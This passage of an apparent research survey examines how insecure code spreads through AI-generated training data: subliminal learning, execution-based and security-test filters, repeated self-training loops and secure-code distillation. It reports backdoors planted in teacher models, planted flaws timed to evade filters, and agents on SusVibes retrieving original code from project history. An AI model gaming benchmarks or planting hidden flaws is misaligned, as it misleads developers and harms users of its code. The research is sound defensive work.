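In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning is a side effect of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on whose size is set by its rank. In their experiments with number sequences, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, which varied with the animal preference being tested, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model.

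The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before a conversation. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt from its training, and in 12.9% without any system prompt.

Both teams found subliminal learning only under low-rank training, and both found that a single direction in the add-on accounts for most of the effect. Blank and colleagues regard subliminal learning as a special case of a broader process in which a student learns whatever vector acted on its teacher. They also observed this broader process when they trained whole models, though it was weaker and less consistent. Nief and colleagues conclude that the channel is too fragile to transmit behaviour reliably. Under either view, a developer who trains all of a student's parameters on a teacher's code has little reason to expect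 subliminal learning.

Subliminal learning also works mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. Blank and colleagues attribute this to differences in how models represent concepts internally. A vector taken from one model helped that model predict its own number sequences, but had little benefit or did harm on another model's sequences. By this reasoning, a published code corpus could pass on hidden traits mainly to students that share the teacher's base model.

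One result from Mansurov and colleagues doesn't fit that rule. They also trained students only on number sequences from teachers that had been trained for the science tests. The smallest student, a different model from the same family as its teacher, scored 56.3% on the easier test, compared with 47.4% when its teacher had not been trained for the tests. On the harder test the advantage was only 1.5 points. The Gemma students' scores on the easier test hardly changed after the same training, though the larger one had little room to improve.

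## Tests of filters that run the code

Many dataset builders run the teacher model's code and keep only the programs that work. This filter removes few insecure programs, because most vulnerabilities do not stop a program from working.

### What the filters require

The weakest execution-based filters check only that a program compiles. Others also run it and drop it if it crashes or takes too long. The strongest check its results against tests written by a model or a person.

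*PrivCode++* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates training code under a privacy guarantee, a limit on how much the generated code can reveal about the private code behind it. Its filter dropped the 17,190 programs (34.38% of the total) that failed to compile or crashed. Another model then described each remaining program, and the pipeline removed a further 5.91% because the description did not match the request.

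Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, had one model write short Python programs and inputs for them, to train another model to predict what code does when it runs. They ran all 479,458 pairs of a program and an input and discarded any that crashed, timed out or printed too much, which removed 18% and left 393,000. They then filtered the remaining pairs by difficulty. A small model tried ten times to predict the result of each pair, and they kept only the 119,358 pairs that it got right three times or fewer.

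A filter can also discard a program for reasons unrelated to its quality. Chen and colleagues discarded 9,828 programs, 5,120 of them because ChatGPT, the teacher model, did not supply five usable test inputs. The other 4,708 failed to run.

When a model writes tests with expected results, the tests may be wrong too. In a random sample of the OpenCodeInstruct corpus, solutions passed 72.4% of their tests on average, and most passed either all of them or none. Ahmad and colleagues attribute many of the complete failures to faulty tests or to programs that could not run in practice, for example because they took too long. They attribute many of the perfect scores to the same model having written both the solutions and the tests, which made the two likely to agree. They also had the model grade each solution on whether it met the request, was logically correct and handled unusual cases, but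 security was not a separate criterion.

Using more tests does not always improve the data. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on 70,000 synthetic programs that had passed one, two, three or four model-written tests. Requiring two tests instead of one raised the trained models' benchmark scores by three percentage points, but requiring more than two lowered them. The stricter filters had removed a disproportionate number of hard problems. Better tests helped more than additional ones. The best tests came from showing a model several candidate solutions and asking for tests that at least one of them would fail. Given versions A and B of the database lookup, a model might write a test with a name like `O'Brien`, which only one of them would pass. Gureja and colleagues measured only whether the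 trained models' code worked, so the benefit for security is a guess.

Tests written by people mostly come with existing projects, so filters that use them are common in training sets for coding agents. *AuraForge* lists several collections of real repository tasks with runnable tests. The largest, SWE-rebench V2, has 32,079 tasks. These collections test whether an agent has fixed a reported problem, not whether its code is secure.

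| Pipeline | What a program had to do | Before | After | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PrivCode++* | Compile and run | about 50,000 | about 32,800 | 34% |
| Tang and colleagues | Run on its input without a timeout or very long output | 479,458 | 393,000 | 18% |
| Chen and colleagues | Run on five inputs written by ChatGPT | 20,000 | 10,172 | 49% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Nothing, because the team only recorded test results | about 5 million | about 5 million | 0% |

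### Why vulnerable programs pass

Most vulnerabilities appear only with input that no ordinary user would send, and functional tests rarely include such input, so the pasted query passes the filter.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's attempt to repair code that built a system command from a user's text. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The repair passed because the tests used only harmless text.

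Some flaws do not change what a program returns, so a test that checks only the returned value cannot detect them. In one task from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents had to write the password check for Django, a popular web framework. The secure version takes about the same time whether or not an account has a usable password. An agent's version returned at once for accounts without one, so an attacker could learn which usernames exist by timing the replies.

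Tests that a model writes for its own code can miss the same flaws it missed while writing the code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) describes one attempt by the model Kimi-K3 to write a Java service that imports archives of YAML files, a text format for structured data. Kimi-K3 used the YAML library's default loader, which creates any kind of Java object that the file names, so a hostile file may be able to run code on the server. The model also wrote 27 checks for its code, found and fixed a bug in its handling of damaged archives, and extended the checks to 33. Its service passed all 14 of the benchmark's functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed both sets.

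### How much insecure code passes

Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark, SusVibes, from vulnerabilities in code written by people. They looked for changes to public Python projects that repaired a vulnerability and added tests for it. For each one, they went back to the version just before the repair, removed the vulnerable feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that did not mention security. They accepted a task only if the original vulnerable code passed the project's functional tests and failed the security tests. The human-written functional tests, which averaged about 67 per task, therefore failed to catch the original vulnerability in any of the 186 tasks.

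They tested four models in three agent programs, which give a model tools for reading, editing and running code. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the agent's code passed the functional tests, followed by the percentage on which it also passed the security tests.

| Agent program | Claude 4 Sonnet | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 57.0 / 11.8 | 21.5 / 5.4 | 18.3 / 6.5 | 37.1 / 12.9 |
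| OpenHands | 53.2 / 11.8 | 36.0 / 9.1 | 19.9 / 8.1 | 50.5 / 10.8 |
| Claude Code | 41.4 / 5.9 | 40.3 / 8.6 | 12.9 / 3.8 | 34.9 / 6.5 |

Between 59% and 86% of the code that passed the functional tests was insecure, depending on the combination. These rates are much higher than the roughly 30% calculated earlier for Gemini 3.1 Pro on short tasks, probably because a programmer had already made a security mistake on every SusVibes task.

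The agents in the first study may also have found some answers instead of writing them, which could make both of their scores inaccurate. *AuraForge* reran SusVibes with 26 combinations of agent and model and found that agents retrieved the original code in 16% of 5,174 runs, mostly from the project's saved history.

Newer models write much more working code, but most of it is still insecure on such tasks. In the *AuraForge* tests, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the functional tests on 84.4% of the SusVibes tasks and both the functional and security tests on 21.5%, so about three quarters of its working answers were insecure. Wu, Ge and colleagues found nearly the same proportion for this model on their own 450 tasks, which cover seven programming languages. The six models they tested passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the highest rate for passing both sets was 25.1%, by Claude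 Fable 5.

*AuraForge* provides the most direct measurement of how much insecure code a filter would keep if it used functional tests alone. To train a student model, the team collected solutions from two teacher models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Of the 2,450 solutions that passed their projects' functional tests, 1,815 (74%) were vulnerable, even though the requests in some runs described the weakness to avoid.

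Bai and colleagues report a lower rate from a different kind of experiment. They ran seven agent programs, all using the older model GPT-4o-mini, on 150 security-related tasks and got 1,030 usable results. In 170 of them (16.5%), the code passed the syntax and functional checks but was insecure. This is an undercount, because the team reviewed by hand only the 252 results that the scanner Bandit or a risk score had flagged and could not confirm flaws that both had missed. The 1,030 results also include code that failed the functional checks, so the rate among passing results is higher.

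In 52 of the 170 cases, the agent added a vulnerability that was not in the code it was given. Some agent programs have one copy of the model review another's work, but these reviews did not stop the confirmed cases. In one case, the reviewer checked that a file-reading function was complete but did not check which files a visitor could reach.

### When test feedback makes a program less secure

Tests also guide the teacher if it can run them while it works. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write network software for four jobs: looking up internet addresses (DNS), putting split messages back together (reassembly), forwarding web requests (HTTP) and applying firewall rules. In one setting, the model had a description of the job and one attempt without tests. In another, it could run five to eight functional tests and repair its program. A third added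 a full list of security requirements. The team then attacked each finished program. The table gives the median across models of the share of attacks that succeeded, with the range in brackets.

| Job | No tests | Functional tests | Functional tests and security requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS | 24% (10–33) | 26% (15–37) | 15% (11–23) |
| Reassembly | 2% (0–9) | 0% (0–88) | 0% (0–19) |
| HTTP | 0% (0–25) | 0% (0–42) | 0% (0–25) |
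| Firewall | 0% (0–0) | 0% (0–17) | 0% (0–0) |

Functional tests made almost no difference to the security of the typical model's code. The worst result in each of the four jobs was worse with tests, and the most notable changes came from two models. Attacks on MiniMax-2.5's HTTP programs succeeded 25% of the time without tests and 42% with them, but each setting had only about 12 attacks, so the difference is two attacks and could be chance.

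The change was much larger for Kimi-2.6's reassembly programs. A safe program discards a message whose pieces overlap, because attackers use overlapping pieces to hide harmful content. The instructions told the model to do this. When it had tests to run, Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs that sorted the pieces and joined them without checking for overlap. All three passed every functional test, but 22 of 25 attacks on them succeeded. Without tests, no model's programs for this job had an attack success rate above 9%.

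Li and colleagues suggest that repairing a program to pass tests can open new weaknesses, since the tests reward only working code. The Kimi-2.6 result fits this, but there were only three programs per setting. Every program written with tests passed them the first time the researchers checked, so any such repairs happened while the model was still working. Some programs written without tests did not work at all, and a broken program can be harder to exploit, which may explain part of the general rise. MiniMax-2.5's first DNS programs, for example, failed every functional check.

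Whatever the cause, a filter based on these functional tests would have kept every program written with them, including the three by Kimi-2.6.

### The arithmetic of a filter

The formula in the first section becomes simpler for a single kind of request. Divide the number of flawed programs by the number of secure ones before filtering, then multiply by the ratio of their pass rates:

```
flawed after      flawed before      pass rate of flawed code
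――――――――――――  =  ―――――――――――――  ×  ――――――――――――――――――――――――
secure after      secure before      pass rate of secure code
```

Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 programs, of which 200 are flawed. The rates in the table are illustrative, except those in the last row, which *AuraForge* reports for its security tests.

| Filter | Flawed programs kept | Secure programs kept | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
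| Functional tests that 60% of both kinds pass | 120 | 480 | 20% |
| Functional tests that 70% of flawed and 50% of secure programs pass | 140 | 400 | 25.9% |
| A scanner that catches 60% of flaws and wrongly rejects 5% of secure programs | 80 | 760 | 9.5% |
| The functional tests in the second row, then the scanner | 56 | 380 | 12.8% |
| Security tests that catch 98.6% of flaws and wrongly reject 2.8% of secure programs | 3 | 778 | 0.4% |

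The pass rates affect the flawed share of the corpus only through their ratio. A filter that passed 7% of flawed programs and 5% of secure ones would also produce a corpus with 25.9% flawed programs. The share of data that a pipeline discards therefore doesn't show how secure the remaining data is. *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* asks for several solutions and keeps the first that passes, so more requests yield a program. This leaves the flawed share unchanged if the attempts are independent, because each passing attempt is equally likely to be flawed.

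Secure code could plausibly pass functional tests less often, since it does more and sometimes refuses input. For example, a test for a file server might request a file through an unusual path that a cautious program rejects. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence of this effect. When they had Claude 4 Sonnet identify likely weaknesses before writing code, its functional pass rate fell from 57.0% to 50.0%, although the share of tasks on which its code passed both the functional and the security tests rose from 11.8% to 14.5%.

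Newer models seem to lose less functionality when asked for secure code. Wu, Ge and colleagues added one sentence to every task, asking for code that was also free of plausible vulnerabilities. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of tasks that passed both sets of tests rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the functional pass rate fell by 1.5 points. Two other models improved by 15 points or more with no loss of function, and a fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, barely became more secure. Neither team measured the pass rates of secure and insecure code separately, so the 70% and 50% in the table are illustrative. For the best current teachers, equal rates are probably more accurate.

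A filter can also change the mix of requests in the corpus. A program that needs a database or network connection may fail in a sandbox without one, whether or not the program is secure. Losing these programs would lower the share of flawed code in the corpus, but the remaining database lookups would be no safer, and the student would see fewer of them.

### What running the code can catch

Filters that run the code remove planted flaws that break the program, such as the misspelt library import in the poisoned-teacher experiment. This protection would fail if the sandbox automatically installed missing packages and the attacker had published one under the misspelt name. A competent attacker would also run the programs before planting them.

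Running a program can reveal harmful actions too, such as deleting files or contacting an unknown server. *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* runs programs in containers that limit running time, memory and external calls, to keep unsafe programs from doing damage. A dataset builder could also record every blocked call and discard the program that made it. No published work seems to measure how many planted actions this would catch. It could detect only what a program does during the test, so it would miss code that waits for a certain date or a secret input.

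Some accidental weaknesses make code run slowly or hang. Wu, Ge and colleagues examined failed attempts by Qwen3.8-Max, many of which had deadlocks, slow text-matching patterns or steps whose running time grew with the square of the input size. Attackers can use such weaknesses to tie up a server (CWE-400). A time limit catches them if a test happens to use a large or awkward enough input.

Most other vulnerabilities need a test that attacks the program.

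### Building and checking security tests

A useful security test must fail on vulnerable code and pass on any secure alternative, including one the test's writer did not think of. Tests written for one repair often reject other repairs, as the NocoBase example in the first section showed.

*AuraForge* tries to avoid this by dividing the work between two AI agents. The first reads the public record of a known vulnerability but cannot see the project's code. It describes what an attacker must never be able to do, the different ways to attempt it, and the details that may vary between correct programs. The description leaves out defences so that the tests do not favour any one of them. The second agent has the vulnerable code and writes a test for each form of attack. A test for cross-site scripting, for example, checks that the page contains no script that would run, so any method of preventing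 this passes.

The pipeline then runs the tests on the historical vulnerable version and the repaired one. It accepts the tests only if both runs finish without errors and at least one test fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the repaired one. This produced 679 tasks from 344 projects, covering 177 types of weakness.

One vulnerable and one repaired version are too few to show that a test is reliable, so the team also ran the tests on the 2,450 solutions that had passed the functional tests. The new tests rejected 98.6% of the vulnerable solutions and 2.8% of the secure ones. The human-written tests for the same tasks rejected 98.3% of the vulnerable solutions and 16.7% of the secure ones. On 33 of the 183 tasks that had at least one secure solution, the human-written tests rejected every secure solution, so filtering with them would have removed those tasks from the training data.

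The 98.6% is probably too high. The two sets of tests agreed in 93% of cases, and the team took those results as correct. Code with a flaw that both sets missed therefore counts as secure. Each set also checks for only one known vulnerability, so a solution with a different flaw can pass.

Wu, Ge and colleagues took 226 vulnerabilities from an existing collection and added 100 Java cases that five security experts prepared from their own companies' code. The experts found the collection's tests unfit for use. Some tests only searched the program's text for certain words, so a solution could pass by including those words in a comment. The experts rewrote every test, with the help of an AI agent, to attack the running program from outside.

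Their functional tests had to pass on both the vulnerable and the repaired version, and their security tests had to pass only on the repaired one. The team also copied the lines of the repair into the vulnerable program as comments. This did not change the program's behaviour, so the security tests had to fail on this version too. Of the 326 cases, 315 had usable tests, and 247 passed the later checks of the task descriptions and environments. The team chose 150 of these for the benchmark.

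Li and colleagues used a third method, writing a secure version of each of their four network programs (about 900 lines in total) in which they could switch off each defence separately. They counted an attack as a valid test only if the secure version blocked it and it succeeded with the matching defence switched off.

All of this takes much more work than running a program to see if it crashes. In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, an expert's review took 20 to 45 minutes per case. If 2% of the requests in a corpus of five million needed such a review, as many as the database lookups in the first section's example, the reviews would take 33,000 to 75,000 hours, or roughly 17 to 38 years of full-time work for one person.

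*AuraForge* avoids most of that labour but loses much of its data. Of 863 candidate vulnerabilities in JavaScript and TypeScript projects, 229 became tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made 2,218 usable attempts at the full set of 679 tasks, and only 594 passed both the functional and the security tests. The passing attempts covered 300 tasks, so this teacher produced no training examples for more than half of the set.

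The larger obstacle for an ordinary synthetic corpus is that its requests come without a known vulnerability, a flawed version or a repaired one. The corpus builder could have a model write both versions, like A and B of the lookup, and keep only the tests that give different results on the two. None of these three teams tried this on a synthetic corpus.

### From the filter to the student

There seems to be no published experiment that poisons a code-writing teacher, filters its programs by running them and then tests the student. De Muri and colleagues, Mansurov and colleagues, and Sumit and colleagues planted backdoor behaviour outside programming, which running code would not test. The effect of execution-based filters on the spread of vulnerabilities is therefore inferred from which programs the filters keep.

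One experiment shows that an execution-based filter can make a student's code run more often. *LLM4Cov* (2026) studied testbenches, the programs that engineers use to check a hardware design in simulation. It compared two copies of a model trained on equal amounts of data. The copy trained on unfiltered data wrote testbenches that compiled and ran for 70.6% of designs, compared with 83.9% for the copy trained only on testbenches that ran. Without this training, the model's rate was 45.8%. The student improved on the property that the filter selected for, as another student did when Improta and colleagues filtered with a scanner. There is little reason to expect a filter that does not select for security to make a student's code more secure.

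*AuraForge* trained a student, a Qwen model with four billion parameters, on 594 successful DeepSeek runs that had passed security tests, but the design does not isolate the effect of those tests. On SusVibes, the student's code passed both the functional and the security tests on 11 tasks (5.91%), up from 4 (2.10%). Its functional passes also rose, from 24 tasks to 52, so much of the gain in security may come from writing more programs that work. The secure share of its working programs rose from about 16% to 21%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few tasks. Isolating the effect of the security tests would require a second student trained on the same number of runs that had passed only the functional tests.

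## Experiments that repeat the training over several generations

The teacher-student experiments cover a single step, but a student can become the teacher of the next model. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues described how errors can then build up from one generation to the next and rare kinds of content can disappear, a decline known as model collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when researchers added each generation's output to the original human data instead of replacing that data.

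Losing rare content could help or hurt security. If most of a model's database code uses parameterized queries, repeated training might eliminate the queries that paste input directly into the SQL string. It might also eliminate the overflow check before `malloc`, which the models that Blain and Noiseux tested usually left out.

### Five rounds on four code models

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Xinyuan Song, Zekun Cai and Liang Zhao repeatedly trained four open code models on programs the models had written. The models were SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion), StarCoder2 (3 billion) and Code Llama (7 billion). In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, and the team fine-tuned it on 5,000 of those programs, chosen by a selection rule.

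The team compared five selection rules. One kept every program. Two applied fixed checks: one kept programs that passed Python's `compile` function, which checks syntax without running the program, and the other rejected short or repetitive programs. The last two used scores from the model. For these, the model wrote 20,000 programs and the team kept the best-scoring quarter. One score was perplexity, which is low for text that the model would be likely to generate. The other compared the probabilities that the model gave to the words "good" and "bad" when prompted about the program.

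The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests, before the first round and after the fifth.

| Model | Start | No filter | Compile | Length and repetition | Own perplexity | Own good/bad score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
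| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 15.9 |

Every model lost more than a third of its starting score under every rule, but the differences between the rules are much less certain. Each score equals a whole number of problems out of 164, as one attempt per problem would give, although the paper describes 200 attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile filter's advantage is therefore 16 solved problems against 7 with no filter. The advantage also appeared late. After the first round, the copy trained with the compile filter solved only 12.2% of problems, while the copy trained without a filter solved 26.2%.

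The compile filter has a clearer effect on the training data. In Qwen2.5-Coder's fifth round, 33.4% of the unfiltered programs ran, compared with 89.8% of those the filter accepted. These figures probably count programs that stopped because of a missing library as having run, as a similar breakdown in the appendix does. In that breakdown, only 4% to 12% of programs finished without any error. The filter does not affect the security of the database lookup, because versions A and B are both valid Python.

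Two further tests suggest that chance plays a large part in the results. In the first, Song and colleagues added 250 fresh, verified examples to each round, 5% of the training data. The model kept 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% with a filter alone and 36% with no filter. In the second, they reversed some of a fixed filter's decisions at random. The model kept 4% of its HumanEval score with 5% of decisions reversed and 26% with 20% reversed, compared with 23% when the filter made no errors. They interpret this as sensitivity to the filter's calibration, but large differences between training runs would produce the same pattern.

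### A reviewer that approves everything

Song and colleagues also give a mathematical argument against letting a model review its own training data. If the model is equally likely to accept every program that it tends to write, its review removes good and bad programs in the same proportions and leaves the mix unchanged. Training on the accepted programs is then the same as training without a filter.

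For a request x, let p(c|x) be the probability that the model writes program c, and r(x,c) the probability that the reviewer accepts it. The share of c among the accepted programs is then

```
              p(c|x) · r(x,c)
q(c|x)  =  ―――――――――――――――――――――
            Σ p(c'|x) · r(x,c')
```

where the sum runs over every program c' that the model might write. If r has the same value κ for all of them, κ cancels out:

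```
              p(c|x) · κ           p(c|x)
q(c|x)  =  ――――――――――――――――  =  ――――――――――――  =  p(c|x)
            κ · Σ p(c'|x)             1
```

The value of κ does not matter. A reviewer that rejects nine out of ten programs at random leaves, on average, the same proportion of insecure programs as one that approves everything.

The proof assumes equal acceptance, and neither it nor the experiment shows that real models reach it. The filter based on the good/bad score always kept the top quarter, so it could not approve everything. It produced the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. The perplexity filter does not fit the assumption because it favours the model's most typical code. If a model usually omits an overflow check, such a filter would probably favour programs without one.

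The argument also applies to fixed rules that treat flawed and secure programs alike, as the compile filter does with versions A and B. The same model could do better as a reviewer if it recognises the flaw when asked, as the models Blain and Noiseux tested usually did.

Song and colleagues also prove that training on AI-reviewed code stays close to training on human-reviewed code if the two reviewers' acceptance probabilities never differ by much for any program. This condition is demanding for security because an AI reviewer violates it by always accepting one type of vulnerability that people always reject, even if the two agree on everything else.

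### Ten generations measured by perplexity

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, ran more generations with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 Python samples from a public set that had been filtered to keep only programs that ran. The fine-tuned model then wrote a new set of the same size by continuing the first 128 tokens of the samples, and they trained the next model on that set. They repeated this for ten generations and describe no further filtering.

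The team measured the change by calculating the perplexity of each generation's output using the model from the first fine-tuning. Both the average and the spread rose over the generations, so the programs became less predictable for that model, and their predictability varied more.

Perplexity shows that the code changed, but not whether it became worse. If later models had switched from concatenated queries to parameterized ones, perplexity under the first model might also have risen. The starting set came from another model, StarCoder2, although the paper treats it as real data, so the experiment does not compare human code with generated code.

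Evertz and colleagues warn that declining models may introduce subtle bugs or vulnerabilities, but they did not count any.

### Why some loops improve the model

Training a model on its own code does not always make it worse. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 competition problems, then trained them on the results after removing only empty and one-line answers. All six models improved. The largest gain was for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, whose score on recent LiveCodeBench problems rose from 42.4% to 55.3%.

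The team attributes this more to how it sampled the answers than to whether they were correct. A cut-off removed the model's least likely tokens, so training taught the model to avoid them. In one test, the sampling settings were so random that about 62% of the outputs contained no code, and the model trained on them still reached 48.1%.

That experiment lasted one round, but others have lasted several. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) describes three rounds in which a strict check accepted only programs that launched cleanly. The share of programs that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 42.2% on types of task kept out of training. In *SPECTRUM* (2026), a model trained for five rounds on its own unselected code kept 66.4% of the variety it had originally shown across 64 attempts at a problem. A modified training method raised that to 89.9%.

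Some of the fastest reported collapses may also come from how the software makes random choices. A number called the seed fixes the random choices a language model makes when it writes text. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) studied vLLM, a widely used program for running models. If a user sets one seed for a whole batch, vLLM makes the same random draws for every request, so unrelated texts repeat certain phrases. Training on those texts makes the phrases more likely, and using the same seed in the next generation favours them again.

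In one model's output, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations when the seed stayed the same, but ended at 0.95 when the seed changed each generation. The output was text rather than code, and nobody seems to have checked whether repeated seeds contributed to the decline of the code models. Repeated seeds are not the only cause of decline, because three of the eight models, including two from the Qwen family, became incoherent even when every request had its own seed.

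### Following a flaw through the generations

Neither Song and colleagues nor Evertz and colleagues measured the share of vulnerable programs in each generation. An appendix to *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* defines seven measures of code quality, including a security score, but none of the paper's filters or results use that score. It is one minus the probability of unsafe behaviour, such as a dangerous system call or insecure data loading. The probability is averaged over the inputs expected for the task, so version A could score almost perfectly unless those inputs included attacks.

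If each model imitates its training data exactly, the previous section's filter formula applies again in every round, so small differences in pass rates compound and the measurement could give surprising results. The first three rows below show this calculation with that section's illustrative pass rates.

| What happens in each round | Flawed at the start | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
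| The filter passes both kinds equally | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| It passes 70% of flawed and 50% of secure programs | 20% | 25.9% | 57.3% |
| It passes 40% of flawed and 95% of secure programs | 20% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| No filter, temperature 0.8 | 20% | 15.0% | 1.4% |
| No filter, temperature 0.8 | 80% | 85.0% | 98.6% |

The last two rows concern temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Below 1, the model picks its most likely tokens more often than it would at 1. If the flaw depends on a choice between two tokens, a temperature of T raises the ratio of their probabilities to the power 1/T. In a loop, a temperature below 1 has this effect in every generation, so a common flaw takes over and a rare one fades. Temperatures above 1 have the opposite effect. At a temperature of 2, a flaw that starts at 10% reaches 25% after one round.

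Real students do not copy their data exactly, so an experiment would have to test this. Every generation would need to answer the same security-relevant requests, which should be kept out of the training prompts. Security tests should check the answers, because a scanner would miss some flaws and might register a change in style as a change in security. The hostile-input tasks of Santos de Moura and colleagues could serve this purpose. About 700 answers per generation would usually be enough to tell a flaw rate of 10% from one of 15%, if the answers were independent.

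The experiment would also need several runs with different seeds, and a parallel chain whose training data contains repaired versions of the flawed programs. Without the parallel chain, researchers could not distinguish inherited flaws from a general loss of ability.

A useful experiment would also have to keep the models competent. After five unfiltered rounds, Qwen2.5-Coder solved so few simple problems that its flaw rate would mean little, so the loops that improved their models would be better starting points. Researchers should report flawed answers as a share of working answers as well as of all answers, because a model can appear more secure by writing less code that runs.

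### How closely the loops resemble practice

The experiments by Song and colleagues and by Evertz and colleagues used models with at most seven billion parameters. Their loops also included almost no new human code, whereas real training collections keep old code and add to it. *AI Code in the Wild* found that AI-written code was concentrated in tests, documentation and code connecting other components, while people still wrote most core logic and security-critical settings. That study covered 2022 to 2025, so the balance has probably shifted.

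The 250 verified examples that Song and colleagues added made up 5% of each round's data. This setup differs from the experiments that avoided collapse, which kept all the original data in the training set.

Researchers still disagree about how much human data is enough to prevent model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. That would affect nearly every current corpus, though the result is about overall performance, not security. Keeping human code in the training data would not by itself stop models from inheriting flaws, because human code has flaws too. It would mainly preserve the existing mixture of secure and insecure examples.

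Developers also test their models between generations and would be unlikely to release one that had lost most of its ability. They can return to an earlier version or change the data. These tests would be more likely to miss a security flaw, since common benchmarks check only whether code works.

Comparing successive commercial releases is a poor substitute for a controlled experiment. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) found higher vulnerability rates in GPT-4o than in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in Llama 3 models than in the older Code Llama. Santos de Moura and colleagues later found that models from every developer they tested had become more secure. Each release differs from the last in its data, design and training, so neither trend isolates the effect of AI-written training code.

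### Revising one program repeatedly

Flaws can also accumulate without any training when a model repeatedly revises the same program. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, began with ten C and Java programs that scanners and experts had found secure. They had GPT-4o revise each one ten times, using each answer as the next input. They repeated this with four kinds of request, producing 400 programs in total: make the program faster, add features, make it more secure, or just improve it.

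The average number of vulnerabilities per program rose from 2.1 in the first revisions to 6.2 in the eighth to tenth. After five revisions, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. Requests for features led to the most vulnerabilities (158) and requests for security to the fewest (38). In one case, the model removed the parameters from a database function in the second revision when it simplified the query. By the fourth revision, the function was building queries by joining strings, as version A does.

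The increase is probably due partly to the programs getting larger. Vulnerabilities rose with complexity, and a program that gains password recovery and several login methods has more places for mistakes. The study used one model from 2024, and nobody reviewed the code between revisions, though a programmer might do so in practice.

Repeated revision can also improve code. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports that all seven models tested solved more HumanEval problems when they repaired their own answers, with most of the gain in the first two rounds. The study measured whether the code worked, so it does not contradict the security results.

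In both studies the model stays the same. The flaws accumulate in the program, and a new conversation starts without them. They could still reach a later model if a programmer published the tenth revision and a crawler collected it. In that case, the rate of flaws in a model's first answers would underestimate the rate in the code that enters the corpus. Shukla and colleagues did not test this, since they did not train a model on the revised programs.

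## Experiments that use generated code to teach security

The repeated-training experiments did not count vulnerabilities. Several teams have run a more direct test by having a strong model write secure code, training a weaker model on it, and checking whether the weaker model's code became more secure. If secure patterns can pass between models through generated code, insecure ones plausibly can too, because training pushes a model toward whatever its examples contain.

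### Secure examples made from descriptions of weaknesses

The usual point of comparison is SafeCoder, which He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, built from code that people had written. A search of 145 million commits yielded 465 usable pairs of flawed and repaired code. In one pair, the flawed function creates an encryption key of 1,024 bits and the repaired one a key of 2,048 bits. SafeCoder trains only on the tokens that differ between the two versions, about 9% of a program on average:

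```
repaired version:   loss = − Σ m(t) · log P(t)
flawed version:     loss = − Σ m(t) · log(1 − P(t))
```

P(t) is the probability the model gives token t, and m(t) is 1 for tokens that differ and 0 for the rest. Training reduces both sums, which makes `2048` more likely and `1024` less likely. The flawed token adds 2.3 to the second sum if the model gives it a probability of 90%, but only 0.1 if the probability is 10%. Ordinary sequence distillation has neither the mask nor the penalty.

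He, Vero and colleagues mixed these pairs with a much larger set of ordinary instructions. On 60 test scenarios, CodeQL classified about 90% of the resulting models' code as secure, compared with about 60% without SafeCoder.

*Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) used generated code instead of searching through commits. The team put the public CWE entries for 44 types of weakness, each with a description and example code, into prompts for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one version of the method, the models wrote a flawed program and then repaired it, and two scanners, CodeQL and SonarQube, had to confirm both the flaw and the repair. The scanners confirmed the flaw in only 475 of 1,560 programs, which led to 856 pairs. In the other version, the models wrote secure programs directly, and the team kept those in which neither scanner found a problem. This gave 15,600 programs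 for about $224. A model then wrote a matching request for each program.

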